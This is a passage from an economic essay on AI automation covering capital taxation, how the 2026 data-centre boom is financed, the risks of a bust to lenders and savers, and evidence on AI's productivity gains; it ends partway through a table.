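Trammell and Patel propose a steep worldwide tax on capital, with higher rates for the richest. They think redistribution could become easier in one respect, because governments would no longer have to worry that high taxes discourage people from working hard. But capital can move abroad much more easily than people can. Suppose investors held equal amounts of capital in two countries, and one of them raised its taxes. If the investors earned 5 percent a year and put all their new investment in the other country, that country would have twice as much of their capital as the first after most of a decade. If they earned 100 percent a year, this would take less than a year.

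Albrecht thinks such a tax would hurt workers even if every country adopted it. Suppose, in the example above, that governments take half of what machines earn after subtracting their loss in value. Savers still want a 5 percent return after tax, so machines must earn 15 percent instead of 10. Investors stop at about three times the original capital instead of 36 times. Workers earn $77 instead of $180, and sharing out all the tax revenue would add only $29.

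This result depends heavily on the assumption that savers insist on a return of exactly 5 percent and will wait as long as necessary for it. The owners of vast fortunes may keep saving at much lower returns because they can't spend what they have, in which case they would bear more of the tax. The damage would also build up gradually, as people invested less than they otherwise would. Governments could also tax consumption, which Korinek and Lockwood (2026) find could become the main source of revenue as AI displaces workers. If AI systems later used a growing share of resources, human consumption might be too small a tax base, and governments would have to tax the systems directly. Korinek and Lockwood compare this to harvesting, because taking too much early on leaves less to grow.

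Governments could also own some of the machines. In the table's example with an elasticity of 2, a public fund that held half of all capital would receive $118, slightly more than workers' total wages. Paying this money out equally would give everyone a stake in automation without a new tax.

These remedies depend on voters still being able to get them adopted. Trammell and Patel think they could, because power can come from being able to cause damage as well as from being needed for production. They mention that AI may let more and more people engineer biological weapons. That seems a poor foundation for democracy, since a government that feared such attacks would have a strong motive to watch its citizens more closely. It would be safer to set up the taxes or the fund while employers still need workers and governments still need the taxes workers pay.

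### Delay, and a change of owners

A bust would probably slow all this down. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual disempowerment scenarios, identifies uninterrupted technological progress as an assumption they share. A long shortage of money for chips and research would interrupt that progress. But existing models would still work, and researchers would still know how to build them, so a bust would probably not stop progress permanently unless the technology was already close to its limits.

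Building fewer machines would also protect workers less than it might seem. With an elasticity of 2, if a bust held capital's growth to fivefold instead of tenfold, capital's share would still rise to 60 percent, rather than 68. The elasticity matters far more than the size of the boom. The main benefit of a delay would be political, because people would have more time to act while they still had leverage. If a country did nothing during a five-year delay, its workers would be in much the same position as before.

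A bust could have a larger effect on who the owners were. Today, people can become rich by founding companies or earning high salaries, and heirs often lose what their parents made. Trammell and Patel expect full automation to end most of this mobility. Almost everything would eventually belong to the people who were richest when full automation arrived, or to their heirs, if they saved heavily and invested well. A crash just before then could therefore determine which families were richest for generations.

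A crash in AI shares could change which billionaires own the industry while changing little for everyone else. For example, one investor might hold $100 billion in AI shares and another $50 billion in government bonds. If AI shares fall by 80 percent, the first investor has $20 billion left, and the second can buy a large part of the industry. When AI later succeeds, the second investor is the richer one.

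Ownership would spread only if the buyers in a bust represented many people, as a pension fund or a public fund does. Small investors are more likely to be sellers, because someone who has lost a job may have to sell shares at the bottom of the market to pay the rent. They may never be able to buy many of the most valuable assets, because ordinary savers can rarely buy shares in private companies. Those companies' share of US corporate capital has risen from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent now, according to Trammell and Patel.

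A public fund that bought shares during a bust would get them cheaply, but it would also have to keep them. If a later government sold the shares to close a budget deficit, they would go to whoever could afford them, and once machines did most of the work, few people could earn enough to buy them back.

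## How the boom is financed and who would bear the losses

Anyone who buys AI shares or data centres cheaply after a crash will buy them from someone who has lost money, and who that is depends on how the boom was financed. Until recently, the largest technology companies paid for most of their data centres with income from advertising, software and online shopping, so their shareholders took most of the risk. In 2026 these companies have borrowed heavily, and OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to pay for much more computing than they can yet afford.

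### Where the hyperscalers' money comes from

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to spend more than $740 billion on data centres and other long-lived assets in 2026. TechCrunch tallied that total from their October earnings reports, and Global Rift's *The AI Boom Has a Payback Problem, Not a Demand Problem* (2026) compares it with the companies' free cash flow.

| Company | Planned capital spending, 2026 | Latest free cash flow |
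|---|---|---|
| Amazon | About $220 billion | −$42.4 billion over 12 months |
| Alphabet | Up to $205 billion | −$9.1 billion in the third quarter |
| Microsoft | About $170 billion | +$18.6 billion in the third quarter |
| Meta | Up to $145 billion | −$2.1 billion in the third quarter |

Microsoft has cash left over partly because its new capacity is behind schedule. The bond manager PIMCO estimates that the five largest cloud companies will put 94 percent of the cash from their operations into capital spending in 2026 and 2027, up from 40 percent in 2023. That would leave 6 percent for dividends, takeovers and repaying debt.

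They borrow to fill the gap. S&P Global Market Intelligence, a financial data company, counts $326 billion of borrowing this year by these four companies and Oracle, three times last year's total. Some of the debt lasts for decades, including Meta bonds that run to 2065 and a 100-year note from Alphabet (Rijo, 2026, *AI's debt bill*). Long loans make a hyperscaler safer because, for example, Meta would not have to refinance its 2065 bonds during a crash in 2027. They are riskier for the buyers, who depend on one company for decades unless they sell, perhaps at a loss.

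Estimates of the whole industry's new debt depend on what they include. Lichtenberg's *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (2026) reports that the US Federal Reserve (the Fed) counted more than $680 billion of new debt for advanced computing by October, about five times the total for all of 2023. EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026) contrasts this with a lower estimate and explains that even the Fed's figure leaves out some private placements, which are loans companies arrange directly with a few investors. The Bank of England counts only hyperscalers' bonds and expects just over $305 billion of them this year, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026).

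### Promises that don't count as debt

A hyperscaler can also get a data centre without borrowing itself. Investors set up a special-purpose vehicle, which borrows, say, $10 billion and builds the centre, and the hyperscaler signs a long lease. Lenders accept the deal because they trust the hyperscaler to pay the rent. The lease does not appear as debt in the hyperscaler's accounts until it starts.

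Two other kinds of promise work similarly. A take-or-pay contract obliges a company to pay for something, such as computing or electricity, even if the company doesn't use it. A residual value guarantee obliges a company to make up the difference if an asset turns out to be worth less than an agreed amount.

In November the Fed examined these promises closely for the first time. At Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle, it found more than $1 trillion of leases that had not started and more than $2 trillion of take-or-pay contracts and guarantees. The same companies' ordinary debt should pass $800 billion by the end of the year. The Bank of England puts hyperscalers' potential exposure at slightly more than $4 trillion, but that includes debt they have already issued, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026).

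These totals are upper limits. Many payments are years away, and a company pays on a guarantee only if the asset loses enough value. In *The Rot-Bomb Bubble* (2026), the technology critic Ed Zitron adds OpenAI's and Anthropic's commitments to the Fed's $3 trillion and gets $4.6 trillion. His sum can count the same computing twice, once when OpenAI promises to pay Oracle for it and again when Oracle promises to pay its landlord, although Oracle would still owe the rent if OpenAI stopped paying.

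These promises also limit how much a hyperscaler could save by cancelling construction in a bust. By Zitron's figures, Google has about $924 billion of purchase commitments, of which $213 billion falls due within the next year. That is more than Alphabet's capital spending in 2026. A company with commitments that large would have less cash to buy failed rivals than its income suggests.

### Anthropic's losses and OpenAI's

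Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, raised $81.3 billion in November by selling shares at $83 each in the largest stock-market flotation in history. The shares closed their first day of trading, 19 November, at $97.17, which valued the company at about $1.76 trillion. Because Anthropic sold only about 5 percent of itself, that valuation rests on trades in a small part of its shares. *Economists Are Hyperventilating Over the AI Bubble* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the price soon fell by 12 percent in a day. If it fell from the first day's close, it would have dropped to about $86.

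Anthropic's accounts show a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026, but most of this was not cash. Of the $80.7 billion it lost in the first half of the year, $72.4 billion was a "fair value" charge on convertible notes (loans that the lender can exchange for shares) and similar instruments. If an investor lends a company $1 billion and can exchange the loan for shares now worth $5 billion, the company records a $4 billion loss because what it owes has risen in value. It pays out no extra cash, but its other shareholders end up owning a smaller part of the company.

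Anthropic's operating loss was only $693 million, so the remaining $7.6 billion or so of its loss must have come from items outside its operations. Global Rift adds, citing Fortune, that those operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used. Revenue rose from $4.6 billion in all of 2025 to almost $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue comes from two customers, according to Reuters' reporting on its draft prospectus, so losing either would hurt.

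The larger risk is Anthropic's commitments to buy computing. Its draft prospectus in September listed at least $518 billion of them over about a decade, including $111 billion to Google and $110 billion to Amazon. By the flotation, the total had reached $895 billion. Anthropic cannot cancel more than $435 billion of that, by Zitron's reading of its filing. About half of the total falls due by 2030, which would be roughly $112 billion a year if spread over the four years from 2027. Anthropic's revenue is running at about $68 billion a year.

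OpenAI took in $5.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and spent $3.7 billion more than that in cash, according to The Information, a technology news site. Its revenue reached an annual rate of about $50 billion by the end of September, more than twice the first-quarter rate, but was still at that level at the end of November. OpenAI has committed about $1.4 trillion to infrastructure over eight years, an average of $175 billion a year. It does not expect to make a profit until 2029 or 2030, when it would need revenue of nearly $200 billion. To reach that, its revenue would have to grow by 40 to 60 percent a year from now on.

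Microsoft depends heavily on OpenAI for its AI revenue. By Zitron's account, OpenAI supplied $24.1 billion of the roughly $34 billion total in the year to June 2026, and about $10 billion in the following quarter. At $50 billion a year, OpenAI's revenue is $12.5 billion a quarter. If it paid Microsoft in cash, about four-fifths of its revenue that quarter went to one supplier, before it paid its staff or any other cloud company. It could afford this only by raising money from investors.

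### How the same money goes round

Some of those investors are also suppliers, so the financing is circular and can make demand look stronger than it is.

Suppose a chipmaker pays $10 billion for shares in an AI developer. The developer agrees to rent computing from a neocloud for $2.5 billion a year over four years. The neocloud shows this contract to lenders, borrows $6 billion and spends it all on the chipmaker's chips. To reassure the lenders, the chipmaker guarantees that the chips will fetch at least $2 billion if the lenders have to sell them. The chipmaker can now report $6 billion of sales, the neocloud can report $10 billion of future revenue, and the developer has $10 billion in the bank, although no outside customer has paid for anything yet.

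If the developer finds enough customers, its rent covers the neocloud's loan and the chipmaker's shares gain value. But suppose the developer runs out of money after two years. By then it has paid the neocloud $5 billion. The neocloud has spent $2 billion of that on interest and running costs and used the other $3 billion to repay half the loan. It can't find another customer and goes bankrupt. The lenders sell the chips for $1 billion, collect another $1 billion from the chipmaker under its guarantee, and lose the last $1 billion. The chipmaker loses $11 billion, including the value of its shares in the developer, and also loses two customers.

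Each part of this chain exists in practice. *美联储重磅报告* (樊 2026), a summary of the Fed's report by the Chinese business journalist 樊志菁, describes chipmakers that guarantee the resale value of chips bought with borrowed money, often while also investing in the buyers. The European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warns that circular financing makes it hard to tell how much demand for AI there really is.

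What outside customers pay AI companies is one measure of demand. Google and Amazon both own shares in Anthropic and sell it computing, but Anthropic's operations brought in more cash than they used in the first half of the year. OpenAI needed new money from investors to pay its bills, so its computing orders are weaker evidence of demand.

### What CoreWeave pays to borrow

Interest rates can decide whether a data centre makes money. Suppose a company borrows $1 billion to build a data centre that earns $250 million a year after running costs and loses $140 million of its value each year. At 7 percent interest, the company pays $70 million a year on the debt and makes a $40 million profit. At 15 percent, it pays $150 million and loses $40 million.

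*The Perilous State of the AI Trade* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) reports that 96 percent of CoreWeave's debt carries interest of about 7 percent, because most of the customers whose contracts support it have top credit ratings. Buyers of its plain bonds, whose repayment depends on CoreWeave's own ability to pay, want a return of 15 to 16 percent.

CoreWeave does not pay that higher rate on its existing debt. Even if the other 4 percent of its debt cost 15.5 percent, its average rate would be only about 7.3 percent. Investors get a higher return on existing bonds by paying less for them. For example, someone who paid about $78 for a $100 bond that pays $9 a year and has five years left would earn 15.5 percent a year. The issuer would still pay $9 a year, but would have to offer close to 15.5 percent to sell a similar new bond.

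So the higher rate mainly threatens CoreWeave's ability to fund its next data centres and refinance any old loans. It could still borrow more cheaply against a contract with Microsoft or Meta, but that would make it more dependent on them. *AI to supply 75% of S&P 500 earnings growth next year, Barclays* (Rijo, 2026) also reports that neoclouds are struggling to borrow. This supports Wheeler and Blakeley's argument, since lenders are already favouring the largest firms before any bust.

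### Two sell-offs

On 5 November, the Nasdaq 100 was down 5.9 percent during trading, putting its companies on course to lose more than $2 trillion of market value in a day. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) linked the fall to the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections, which investors feared would slow data centre construction. UBS analysts estimated that construction pauses could put at risk about 30 percent of the US capacity expected in 2028.

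Higher interest rates had already made it harder for neoclouds to raise money. CoreWeave's shares fell 12 percent that day and those of Nebius, another neocloud, fell 15 percent, while Amazon and Alphabet fell only 2 to 2.5 percent. CoreWeave and Nebius had each lost at least half of their value since 6 October. The cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt against default reached a record high.

The sell-off on 4 December began with reports that OpenAI's revenue had stalled at about $50 billion a year. The reports implied that its internal target was a little over $60 billion. CoreWeave fell 12.2 percent and Oracle, which has a $300 billion data centre contract with OpenAI, fell 9.5 percent, but Anthropic's shares rose 4.1 percent. Luke Lango, an investment analyst quoted in Kiplinger's *Nasdaq Drops 586 Points as Tech Stocks Sink*, thought demand was probably moving from one company to another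 rather than collapsing.

Such a move would still hurt the companies that built data centres for OpenAI. Oracle can't make Anthropic take over OpenAI's contract, and Anthropic has already committed to other suppliers. A bust could therefore start among OpenAI's suppliers while total AI spending was still growing.

Neither sell-off was a bust, because most lending and construction continued. Anthropic raised its $81.3 billion two weeks after the first, and PIMCO cites a consensus forecast that the five largest cloud companies will increase their capital spending from about $690 billion in 2026 to $870 billion in 2027. The clearest early sign of a bust is that neoclouds are having trouble borrowing. Microsoft has also begun to supervise some neocloud projects more closely. If hyperscalers cut their 2027 budgets or lenders refused to refinance sound data centres, the downturn would have spread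 beyond share prices.

### The evidence for and against a bubble

Gary Gensler, a former head of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, told CNN in November that AI was "already a bubble". He expected spending to level off and then shrink, causing a recession, but was unsure whether it would be mild. Customers' behavior offers some support for his forecast. Landymore describes companies that received very large bills for Anthropic's coding tools and then limited their spending on them or switched partly to cheaper Chinese models.

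In *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (May 2026), Wang and Chen conclude that AI is a real technological revolution with "localized bubble dynamics". They see more danger in highly valued AI developers, start-ups with thin profits and speculative data centres than in the leading chip and cloud companies. They base this conclusion on a review of other people's evidence, and they propose statistical and financial tests but did not run them.

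One proposed test looks for explosive prices. In an ordinary market, a high price today does not predict a larger rise tomorrow. The test estimates the equation

Δy = α + βy₋₁ + other terms

where y is the price (or the ratio of price to revenue), Δy is its latest change and y₋₁ is its previous level. If β is above zero, the higher the price gets, the faster it rises. Economists have found this pattern in the Nasdaq of the 1990s. But a company whose sales were growing explosively, as Anthropic's have, could produce the same pattern without a bubble, so the test works better on the ratio of price to revenue than on the price alone.

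Other tests compare prices with forecasts of future cash, search for accelerating swings in price, or measure whether publicity is growing faster than earnings. The most useful test here asks whether the equipment can pay for itself:

AI revenue ≥ capital spending ÷ useful life + running costs + cost of capital × money invested

The condition requires about $175 billion a year, plus running costs, on the four hyperscalers' $740 billion if the cost of capital is 7 percent and the average life is six years. With a life of three years, it requires almost $300 billion. Some of the $740 billion pays for things other than AI, but the companies will also have to earn a return on what they spend in other years. Ramzanali cites J.P. Morgan's estimate that the industry needs $650 billion of annual revenue to justify $5 trillion of investment over five years, and a figure of $2 trillion a year from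 the consultancy Bain. OpenAI and Anthropic together now take in about $118 billion a year. Hyperscalers also sell their own AI services, but the revenue they get from OpenAI and Anthropic does not add to what final customers spend.

Wang and Chen's first argument against a pure bubble is that the money is real. Nvidia sold $75.2 billion of data centre equipment in a single quarter. Those sales show that its customers were willing to spend, but not whether they are spending too much. If hyperscalers are overbuilding, Nvidia's sales will still look strong until its customers cut back. Barclays' forecast that AI will supply 75 percent of S&P 500 earnings growth next year has the same problem, since many of those earnings probably come from selling equipment to other AI companies.

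Anthropic's revenue is better evidence against a bubble, because most of it comes from people and businesses that use its models. Wang and Chen also point to experiments in which AI made writers and customer-service staff more productive, and to shortages of chips and power that could justify high prices for a time. But they also cite research by Greenwood and colleagues, which found that after a sharp rise in an industry's share prices, a crash was more likely, though average returns were not necessarily low.

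The evidence fits Wang and Chen's conclusion fairly well. Customers want AI, but OpenAI's and the neoclouds' plans work only if demand grows very fast and lenders stay patient. Most hyperscalers could survive a bust confined to those companies, though Oracle would be in more danger because of its contract with OpenAI.

### From the data centre to the pension fund

Suppose a special-purpose vehicle built a $10 billion data centre with $2 billion from shareholders, $3 billion of risky loans from private credit funds and $5 billion of safer loans from banks and insurers. The vehicle then fails, and the site sells for $4 billion. The banks and insurers have the first claim, so they collect all $4 billion and lose $1 billion. The private credit funds and the shareholders lose everything they put in.

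Now suppose a hyperscaler had guaranteed that the site would be worth $7 billion. It would have to pay the $3 billion shortfall. The safer lenders would recover all their money, and the private credit funds would get back $2 billion of their $3 billion. Half of the $6 billion loss would fall on the hyperscaler's shareholders.

Many of those shareholders are ordinary savers. Using Ramzanali's late-2025 weights, someone with $100,000 in a fund that tracks the US stock market has about $35,000 in seven technology companies. If those companies' share prices halved and nothing else changed, the saver would lose $17,500. A retiree who needed the money that year would have to sell at the low price, while a 30-year-old could wait.

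Savers' money is in the riskier loans too. Lichtenberg lists private credit funds, life insurers, high-yield bond funds and business development companies among the holders. A business development company raises money from investors and lends it to businesses that are often too small or risky for the ordinary bond market. According to 樊, some funds of this kind were already limiting how much investors could withdraw. In a bust, savers could lose part of their investment and be unable to withdraw the rest.

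Large US banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to technology companies, data centre developers, private credit funds, utilities and related borrowers. Much of this is to companies that would probably survive a crash, such as Microsoft or a regional electricity supplier. The ECB expects an AI crash to reach euro area banks mainly through their links with investment funds and other lenders, because their direct exposure is small. According to 樊, US banks have nearly record levels of capital. Household debt is also low compared with the size of the economy. Those are important differences from 2008. But hedge funds' borrowing is the highest since records began in 2013, which makes forced sales more likely.

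### What a crash would cost the economy

Gita Gopinath, a former deputy head of the International Monetary Fund, estimates that a dot-com-sized fall in shares would cost US households more than $20 trillion, the figure Ramzanali uses. The loss would be this large because households now own many more shares than they did in 2000. The estimate does not measure how likely such a fall is. In dollars, households would lose more than they did in the 2008 crisis. But they were worth roughly $180 trillion in late 2025, so they would lose about 11 percent of their wealth, compared with 26 percent in 2008.

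If households cut their yearly spending by 3 cents for every dollar they lost, a $20 trillion loss would reduce spending by $600 billion a year, or about 2 percent of US GDP. The drop could be smaller, because the richest tenth of Americans own most of the shares and can keep spending after a loss. It could be larger if people who own no shares also cut back out of fear.

A crash would also reduce AI investment itself, which Ramzanali says drove most US growth in the first half of 2025. That claim rests on an estimate that AI investment accounted for more than 90 percent of growth, but the estimate does not subtract imported equipment, such as chips from Taiwan. GDP measures what a country produces, so statisticians count spending on a server as investment but subtract it as an import if the server came from abroad. Suppose GDP grows by $100 billion while AI investment grows by $90 billion.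 AI appears to account for 90 percent of the growth, but if $60 billion of the extra investment went on imported equipment, AI added only $30 billion to GDP, or 30 percent of the growth.

The $60 billion is invented, but imports make up so much of a data centre's cost that the real share must have been well below 90 percent. In the same example, if AI investment later fell by $90 billion, imports would fall by $60 billion, so US GDP would at first fall by only $30 billion. Factories in Taiwan and South Korea would bear much of the remaining loss.

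American workers would feel a halt to construction quickly, because electricians and builders lose their work when a project stops, long before its owner defaults. In late 2026, the US economy had little job growth elsewhere to offset such losses. It lost 6,000 jobs in November, and James Knightley, an economist at ING quoted by Xinhua, called construction and manufacturing "the only real areas of encouragement".

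Ramzanali points out that many Americans get health insurance through their employers and would lose it along with their jobs. Some would lose savings too. An engineer at a neocloud might lose their salary, health insurance and the value of their company shares in the same month, whereas a lender to the company would at least have a claim on its chips.

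## Whether AI is raising productivity enough to pay for the investment

Companies can repay the debts that funded the boom only if customers keep paying for AI, and most businesses will do so only if AI saves or earns them more than it costs. Economists estimate those savings by starting with single tasks and working up to the whole economy.

### From one task to the whole economy

Productivity is output for a given amount of input. Labour productivity is output per hour of work. Total factor productivity is output per combined unit of labour and capital, so it doesn't rise just because a company buys more machines.

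The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu applied a simple formula to AI in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024):

gain in total factor productivity = share of the economy's tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks

If decorating cakes makes up 10 percent of a bakery's costs, and a machine makes decorating 30 percent cheaper, the bakery's total costs fall by 3 percent. The formula is the same calculation applied to a whole country. It is accurate only for fairly small changes, because people would find many new uses for a task that became almost free.

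Acemoglu estimated that AI could help with about 20 percent of US work, measured by its value, and that within ten years businesses would find it profitable to automate 23 percent of that work, or 4.6 percent of the total. Two early experiments suggested that AI cut labour costs by an average of 27 percent. Labour made up about 53 percent of the cost of the tasks, so their total cost would fall by 14.4 percent. Multiplying 4.6 percent by 14.4 percent gives a productivity gain of 0.66 percent over ten years, or less than 0.07 percent a year.

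Arnon (2025), in *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, used the same method but argued that Acemoglu had misread one of the inputs, the ratings of how much of each task AI could do. Acemoglu left out tasks rated at 50 to 90 percent, and including them doubles the exposed share of the economy to 40 percent. Arnon, of the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, projects a productivity gain of 1.5 percent by 2035 and 3.7 percent by 2075.

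Arnon kept the assumption that 23 percent of exposed tasks are worth automating, which now looks like the most outdated input. It comes from a study of computer vision, in which a company might have to build a separate system for each job, whereas one language model can do thousands of jobs. Nobody has measured the equivalent figure for 2026, but AI agents' fast progress on the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects suggests it is now much higher. The last row of the table therefore assumes that half of exposed tasks are worth automating. It also assumes that AI cuts the labour costs of those tasks by 40 percent, which Arnon expects only in later decades. All three rows use Acemoglu's figure for labour's share of costs.

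| Inputs | Exposed work | Worth automating | Labour cost saving | Productivity gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, 2024 | 20% | 23% | 27% | 0.66% |
| Arnon's starting values, 2025 | 40% | 23% | 25% | 1.23% |
| Illustration for 2026 | 40% | 50% | 40% | 4.26% |

The ratings behind the 40 percent are also several years old. *The Jagged Global Economy* (2026) stresses that such ratings measure what is technically feasible, and that people in several occupations use AI far less than the ratings suggest.

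A country gets the full gain from AI only when every business that could profit from it is using it. In early October 2026, 24.6 percent of US businesses were using AI, up from 17.3 percent in November 2025, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, which draws on a Census Bureau survey. Among businesses with at least 250 employees, the share was 40.7 percent (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). An executive order made the Bureau replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in its questions from 19 October, so later answers may not be comparable with earlier ones.

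FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) gives a much higher figure, with more than half of businesses paying for AI in September. It uses data from Ramp, a corporate card company whose customers are probably keener on new technology than the average business. Both measures count a law firm with one chatbot subscription the same as one that uses AI for every contract.

The formula also leaves out any effect of AI besides making existing tasks cheaper. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* argues that the largest effects could come from faster research, and that even a modest shift towards research that relies on computing could double productivity growth. Arnon says his projections omit new products, changes in quality and effects on innovation, among other things. The gain could therefore be much larger than 4 percent, but that would depend on discoveries that nobody can yet include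 in the formula.

### Trials of workers

The case for large savings rests mainly on trials that compare people working with and without AI. Arnon lists seven studies from 2023 to 2025, with gains of roughly 10 to 55 percent and an average of about 25 percent. In one, Noy and Zhang gave about 450 professionals short writing tasks and let half use ChatGPT. Those with ChatGPT took 40 percent less time, and graders rated their work 18 percent higher. Cui and colleagues studied almost 5,000 software developers at three companies and found that those with an AI coding assistant completed 26 percent more tasks.

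Experienced people doing familiar work may gain less. In 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, randomly allowed or banned AI on 246 tasks that 16 programmers had chosen from their own projects. The programmers took 19 percent longer when they could use AI, but they believed it had made them 20 percent faster. That is a good reason to be wary of surveys that ask people how much time they save. The tools have improved greatly since then, and METR's follow-up in early 2026 suggested that AI was speeding programmers up. But the comparison was unreliable because many programmers refused to do some of their tasks without AI.

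Anthropic has studied many more tasks, though without a control group. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Real-World Data Shows Claude Boosting Productivity, Anthropic Says*, the company analysed 100,000 conversations with its Claude models. It estimated that work that would otherwise take about 90 minutes took roughly 80 percent less time with Claude. If the whole economy made similar gains, US labour productivity could grow by an extra 1.8 percentage points a year for a decade.

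The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half* reported that Anthropic later lowered this estimate to between 1.0 and 1.2 points because Claude sometimes fails. Claude's success rate fell to 50 percent on tasks that would take a person about 3.5 hours. In ordinary conversations, where users could correct Claude along the way, Anthropic estimated that the rate would fall to 50 percent only on tasks of about 19 hours. Tasks that AI can't speed up would lower the estimate further. For example, if AI drafts a contract in an hour instead of a day, but a partner still takes a week to approve it, the client hardly gets it any sooner.

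Even the lower estimate is many times Acemoglu's. Anthropic sells the product it is assessing, and it had to estimate how long people would have taken without Claude. Its figures are best read as what could happen if most workers used AI well.

### Surveys of firms

Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Although 69 percent of the firms used AI, nine in ten executives reported that it had not affected productivity or employment at their firm over the past three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.4 percent over the next three years.

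A worker can save a lot of time on a task without the firm noticing. If AI saves 25 percent of the time on tasks that fill a tenth of an employee's week, the employee saves 2.5 percent of the week, or one hour out of 40. If a quarter of the country's employees each save that hour, the total is about 0.6 percent of all hours worked. Some of them will spend the hour on work that earns the firm nothing, and others will finish work early.

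The executives used AI for only 1.5 hours a week on average. Yotzov and colleagues published their results in February and revised them in March, so the survey also doesn't cover models released since then. But the Census Bureau found similar results. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok 2026) reports that 95.7 percent of US businesses surveyed between November 2025 and February 2026 saw no effect of AI on their employment, and the rest were split almost evenly between increases and decreases. Most of those businesses did not use AI at all, so the result is weak evidence about firms that use it heavily.

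### Official statistics

US labour productivity is growing faster than it did in the 2010s. It has grown by an average of 2.2 percent a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5 percent between 2007 and 2019. In the third quarter of 2026, it rose at an annual rate of 3.6 percent and was 2.1 percent higher than a year earlier, according to Times of Oman's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026).

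AI can't explain most of this improvement, because the faster period began three years before ChatGPT. Growth over the past year was also slightly below the average for that period, even though many more businesses now use AI. AI may have prevented a slowdown, but the totals can't show whether it did.

The effect Arnon expects would also be too small to see in the official productivity figures. He estimates that AI added 0.01 percentage points to total factor productivity growth in 2025 and will add at most about 0.2 points a year, in the early 2030s. In early 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics revised its estimate of average labour productivity growth since 2019 by as much, from 2.0 to 2.2 percent, mainly because people had worked fewer hours in 2024 and 2025 than it had thought. Quarterly revisions can be even larger. The Bureau first put growth in the second quarter of 2026 at 1.4 percent,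 in *Productivity and Costs* (2026), and raised it to 2.1 percent three months later. Anthropic's figure, an extra 1.0 to 1.2 points a year, is large enough that the increase should be visible despite such revisions if it lasts for several years.

The data centre boom makes productivity figures harder to interpret. *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (Wiseman, 2026) reports that investment in information processing equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4 percent. When a US company designs and sells more AI chips without hiring many people, output per hour rises, even if the buyers never use the chips profitably. Some of the productivity growth could therefore disappear in a bust.

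### The productivity J-curve

Weak early figures don't prove a technology has failed. In *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson argued that a major technology can make productivity look worse before it looks better. Before it benefits, a firm must redesign its work, retrain its staff and organise its data. Official statistics count the hours people spend on this but mostly leave out the value of the resulting processes, skills and data.

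Suppose a company with 100 employees and annual sales of $20 million assigns ten of them to reorganise the business around AI, and its sales fall to $18 million. Measured productivity drops by 10 percent. The company now has procedures that will be useful for years, but the statistics don't count them as output. When the ten employees return to their normal work, sales rise to $22 million. Measured productivity rises by 22 percent, partly because the statistics don't count the procedures as an input either. On a graph, the dip and the later rise look like the letter J.

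The size of the error in total factor productivity is roughly:

true growth − measured growth = i × gᵢ − k × gₖ

Here i is what firms spend on these uncounted assets as a share of output, and gᵢ is the growth rate of that spending. k is the share of output that the existing assets produce, and gₖ is the growth rate of their stock. If firms spend 2 percent of output on reorganisation and increase that spending by 30 percent a year, the first part is 0.6 percentage points. If the existing assets produce 1 percent of output and their stock grows by 20 percent a year, the second part is 0.2 points. True productivity growth is then 0.4 points higher than the official figure. Years later, when firms have stopped increasing their spending but have accumulated many of these assets, the official figure will be too high.

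Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated that counting the hidden assets connected with computer hardware and software would have raised measured US total factor productivity at the end of 2017 by 15.9 percent.

But a company that wastes a year on a useless AI project will also report lower productivity, so early figures like those of 2026 fit both a bubble and a slow success. A better test would follow similar firms over several years. If the J-curve explains the weak results, those that reorganised in 2024 should be pulling ahead of the rest by 2027 or 2028. Without a deadline like this, optimists could explain away disappointing figures indefinitely.

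People may need time to learn how to use AI. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) found that experienced users attempted more valuable tasks and were more likely to succeed. But they may have been more skilled from the start, since people who get poor results tend to stop using a product.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect the pace of AI's effects to depend on organisations, even if AI keeps improving quickly. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified answers and on open-ended ones. A programmer can test whether code runs, but a hospital that lets AI rearrange its wards may need months to find out whether patients are better off.

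AI might partly remove this obstacle by doing some of the reorganisation itself. New companies can also build their work around AI from the start, and Yotzov and colleagues found more AI use in younger firms. But new firms need years to take a large share of the market from old ones, and the owners of the data centres must pay interest in the meantime.

### The revenue the build-out needs

The two revenue estimates that Ramzanali cites measure different things. J.P. Morgan's analysts estimated that it would take $650 billion a year in revenue to give investors a 10 percent return on the AI build-out the bank expects by 2030. The consultancy Bain estimated that cloud companies would need $2 trillion a year in revenue to keep spending about $500 billion a year on data centres, if they spent the usual quarter or so of their revenue on construction and equipment. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and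 Meta together already plan to spend more than $500 billion in 2026, though not all of it on AI.

AI companies sell worldwide, and world output is roughly $120 trillion a year. The next table applies the three productivity gains to that total and shows how much of the savings AI sellers would have to collect.

| Inputs | Yearly savings worldwide | Share needed for $650 billion | Share needed for $2 trillion |
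|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, 2024 | $0.8 trillion | 82% | More than all |
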